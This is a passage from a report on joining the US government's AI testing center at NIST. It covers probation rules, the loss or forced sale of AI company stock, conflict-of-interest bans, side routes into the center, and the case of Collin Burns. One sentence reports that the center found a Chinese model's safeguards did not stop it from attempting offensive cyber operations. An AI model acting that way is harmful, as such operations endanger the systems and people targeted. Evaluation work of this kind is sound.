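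New employees may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which NIST will dismiss them unless it certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest." NIST can consider the agency's needs as well as the employee's performance. President Trump introduced the certification requirement by executive order in April 2025. Before then, employees on probation kept their jobs unless the agency acted to remove them.

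Federal hiring usually takes three to six months, and longer if the job needs a security clearance. NIST's application is short, with a two-page résumé and four optional questions. Applicants must certify that they wrote the answers themselves, without a consultant or an AI model. Candidates would be wise to keep their current jobs until they have a final offer and a start date.

### What happens to company stock

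AI companies pay employees partly in stock that vests, or becomes theirs, over months or years. Employees who resign normally lose any unvested stock. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026, told Axios that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Coxon was not joining the government, but someone who resigned at the same point to work at the center would normally lose the stock too.

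Even a tiny stake in an AI company can be worth more than a year's federal salary. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, one millionth of the company was worth $1.5 million, more than seven years' salary at the federal pay cap.

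People who leave a company keep the stock that has already vested, but federal conflict-of-interest law may prevent them from holding it once they join the government. The law makes it a crime for federal employees to work personally and substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Investments held by a spouse or minor child count as the employee's own. Testing a company's model could easily affect the value of that company's shares, and perhaps those of its competitors.

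Instead of selling an investment, an employee can sometimes stay out of any work that affects the company, or the agency can grant a waiver if the investment is too small to influence the employee's judgment. Standing exemptions also cover diversified funds and up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of the companies involved in a matter. The $15,000 exemption does not cover shares in a private company.

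NIST can order an employee to sell shares in a company if staying out of matters that affect it would keep the employee from doing a central part of the job. That would probably apply to someone hired to test leading AI models who owned a large stake in one of the developers. The employee would normally have up to 90 days to sell. Options raise the same conflict because their value depends on the share price. Someone with vested options might have to exercise them and sell the shares, or let the options lapse.

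Selling the shares may be hard, because private companies often restrict sales and employees of a newly public company commonly have to wait several months. Until the sale, the center would have to give the new employee other work, which is harder in a small office.

A certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics can postpone the tax on a required sale, but the employee must have it before selling. If the employee puts the proceeds into US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days, the capital gains tax is not due until the employee sells those investments. The certificate does not postpone tax on ordinary income, such as the taxable pay that often comes from exercising stock options. It also cannot replace unvested stock.

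### Past and future employers

Even after a new employee sells their stock in a former employer, federal ethics rules generally bar them from testing its models or working on other matters involving the company until a year after they left it, unless the agency authorizes it. A company could reduce the financial loss by letting a departing researcher's stock vest early. But if it made a special payment of more than $10,000 because of the government job, the researcher would normally have to stay out of matters involving the company for two years.

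Employees must also stop working on matters that affect a company once they start discussing a job there. After leaving the government, they can join an AI company, but they can never try to influence federal officials on its behalf about a specific case they worked on. A researcher who had tested a company's model could take a technical job there, but probably could not represent the company in discussions with the government about that test. A two-year ban covers cases under the employee's official responsibility during the last year of service.

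Senior officials face an additional one-year ban on contacting their former agency to influence it on someone else's behalf. In 2026, the ban applies to employees whose base salary, excluding locality pay, is at least $197,220. Ordinary technical staff have base salaries below that threshold, but the ban would cover a critical technical expert earning NIST's special maximum of $292,300.

### A hypothetical two-year stay

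A hypothetical engineer earns a cash salary of $350,000 at an AI company and would earn $197,200 at the center. The engineer owns $1 million in vested shares and would receive another $1 million in shares over the next two years by staying. To work at the center, the engineer gives up the unvested shares and sells the vested ones. With a certificate of divestiture, the engineer puts the full $1 million from the sale into a diversified fund, which grows by 10 percent over the two years.

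The table compares the engineer's finances after two years at the center with what they would be if the engineer had stayed at the company and kept all the shares. It leaves out taxes, benefits and any new stock grants.

| | Share price halves | Share price unchanged | Share price rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salary** | | | |
| Lost salary | $305,600 | $305,600 | $305,600 |
| **Equity** | | | |
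| Unvested shares given up | $500,000 loss | $1,000,000 loss | $1,500,000 loss |
| Switching vested shares to a fund | $600,000 gain | $100,000 gain | $400,000 loss |
| Net effect on equity | $100,000 gain | $900,000 loss | $1,900,000 loss |

If the share price does not change, the engineer loses almost three times as much in equity as in salary. If the price halves, the engineer gains more by selling early than they lose in unvested shares. Raising the engineer's pay to $292,300 would recover $190,200 of the lost salary over two years, but would not change the equity loss.

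If the vested shares originally cost $100,000, the sale produces a gain of $900,000. The certificate would postpone about $214,000 in tax on that gain at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent.

The engineer loses salary month by month but loses all the unvested stock on resigning from the company. If the government job ended after a week, the engineer would have lost little salary but would still have given up the $1 million in unvested shares, unless the old employer restored them.

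### Collin Burns's four days

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher, left Anthropic to lead the center in April 2026. The administration removed him after four days, according to Transformer and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* reports instead that Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall. The two accounts may describe the same few days, since a new director can begin work before onboarding is complete.

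A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. SAN attributed the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to explain the removal (Khanna, 2026).

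There is no reliable public confirmation of how much Anthropic equity Burns had, how much he gave up, or whether he had a special arrangement with the company. He would normally have lost any unvested stock when he left Anthropic. He might have kept vested shares, because he lost the government post long before the usual 90-day deadline for selling them.

The case shows that the government can withdraw a job after the recruit has left a company, and that a former employer's politics can matter. How often this happens is unclear from one case, since the director's post is far more politically visible than an engineer's and the administration's dispute with Anthropic was unusual. Paul Christiano's past at OpenAI did not stop him from leading the center's AI safety work well into Trump's second term.

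Recruits cannot easily protect themselves against the same outcome by having their old company promise to rehire them. Such a promise would count as an arrangement for future employment, so they could not work on matters affecting that company while at the center.

### Working at the center without a federal salary

Some researchers can work at the center without giving up their existing jobs. The main routes differ in who pays and who is eligible.

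| Route | Who pays | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Home institution, federal agency or both | Permanent staff of universities, state, local and tribal governments, federally funded research centers and eligible nonprofits |
| Guest researcher post | Usually the home institution or an outside grant | Researchers with funding and a NIST host |
| National Research Council postdoctoral associateship | NIST | US citizens who earned a doctorate in the past five years |
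| Outside fellowship | The fellowship organization or host agency | Depends on the program |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff for up to two years, which can be extended by up to two more. For-profit companies cannot take part. Nonprofits need federal certification, and the employee must normally have spent at least 90 days in a permanent job at the home institution. An engineer at an AI company would therefore have to move to an eligible employer before using this route.

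A borrowed employee's home institution can keep paying their usual salary, even above the federal cap, and the agency can reimburse some or all of it. When the government borrowed Ben Buchanan, an AI policy researcher, from Georgetown University, the university kept paying his salary and benefits and the government reimbursed it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Borrowed staff are still subject to the conflict-of-interest law, and their employers' donors can attract criticism. Buchanan's research center at Georgetown depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, and that foundation's main funder had invested in Anthropic.

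Guest researcher posts suit academics with grants or sabbatical pay. NIST requires US citizenship for employment at the center but says some other forms of engagement may allow remote work, so guest researchers may have more flexibility. A company employee could in principle be a guest researcher, but giving them access to competitors' unreleased models would create a conflict of interest.

National Research Council associateships suit researchers near the start of their careers. NIST, rather than a home institution, funds the salary or stipend, so associateships do not help anyone earn more than the center could offer. The center's applied systems team takes applications in February and August, so an associateship is one of the few ways to join during the 2026 hiring stop.

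The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a fellowship that places US citizens with doctorates, and some engineers with master's degrees, in federal agencies, which usually cover the cost. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, pays its fellows from philanthropic funds. Neither program guarantees a place at CAISI.

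### What the work offers

The center's staff can test and compare unreleased models from several leading companies, while researchers at an AI company usually see only their own employer's. The center also works closely with national security agencies, so staff with security clearances may be able to use classified information about threats and foreign AI systems. Few former technical employees have described the job publicly, so the evidence for these benefits comes mostly from NIST and outside observers.

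The work can reach policymakers quickly. In July 2026, the center and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna cited the result within weeks when he asked Lutnick how the Commerce Department would respond to such risks.

But good research does not ensure influence, because AI companies and federal agencies have no legal duty to act on the center's findings. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by the US center. Khanna complained that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, so researchers cannot assume their work will become public.

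Experience at the center probably helps with later jobs in AI testing, security and policy, because few people have tested several companies' unreleased models. Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board is weak evidence of this, since he was already a prominent researcher. There are no published figures on where the center's former employees go or what they earn.

### Who should consider it

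The terms best suit US citizens who already live near one of the two offices, own little or no AI company stock and want a few years of public service. Academics who can keep their university salaries give up the least. The terms may also suit recent PhDs who value the experience more than the higher pay they could get from a company. For the agent security team, NIST accepted advanced expertise in attacking AI models or securing AI systems as a qualification for the higher pay band, so specialists could qualify without having led a team.

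The terms are worst for an engineer with a large block of stock about to vest, especially one who expects the share price to rise. Waiting to join until the stock vests could be worth more than several years of federal salary. The center is also a poor choice for people who need a secure permanent job or control over what they publish, and it can employ only US citizens. A recent Anthropic employee would also have to weigh the political risk, particularly for a senior post.
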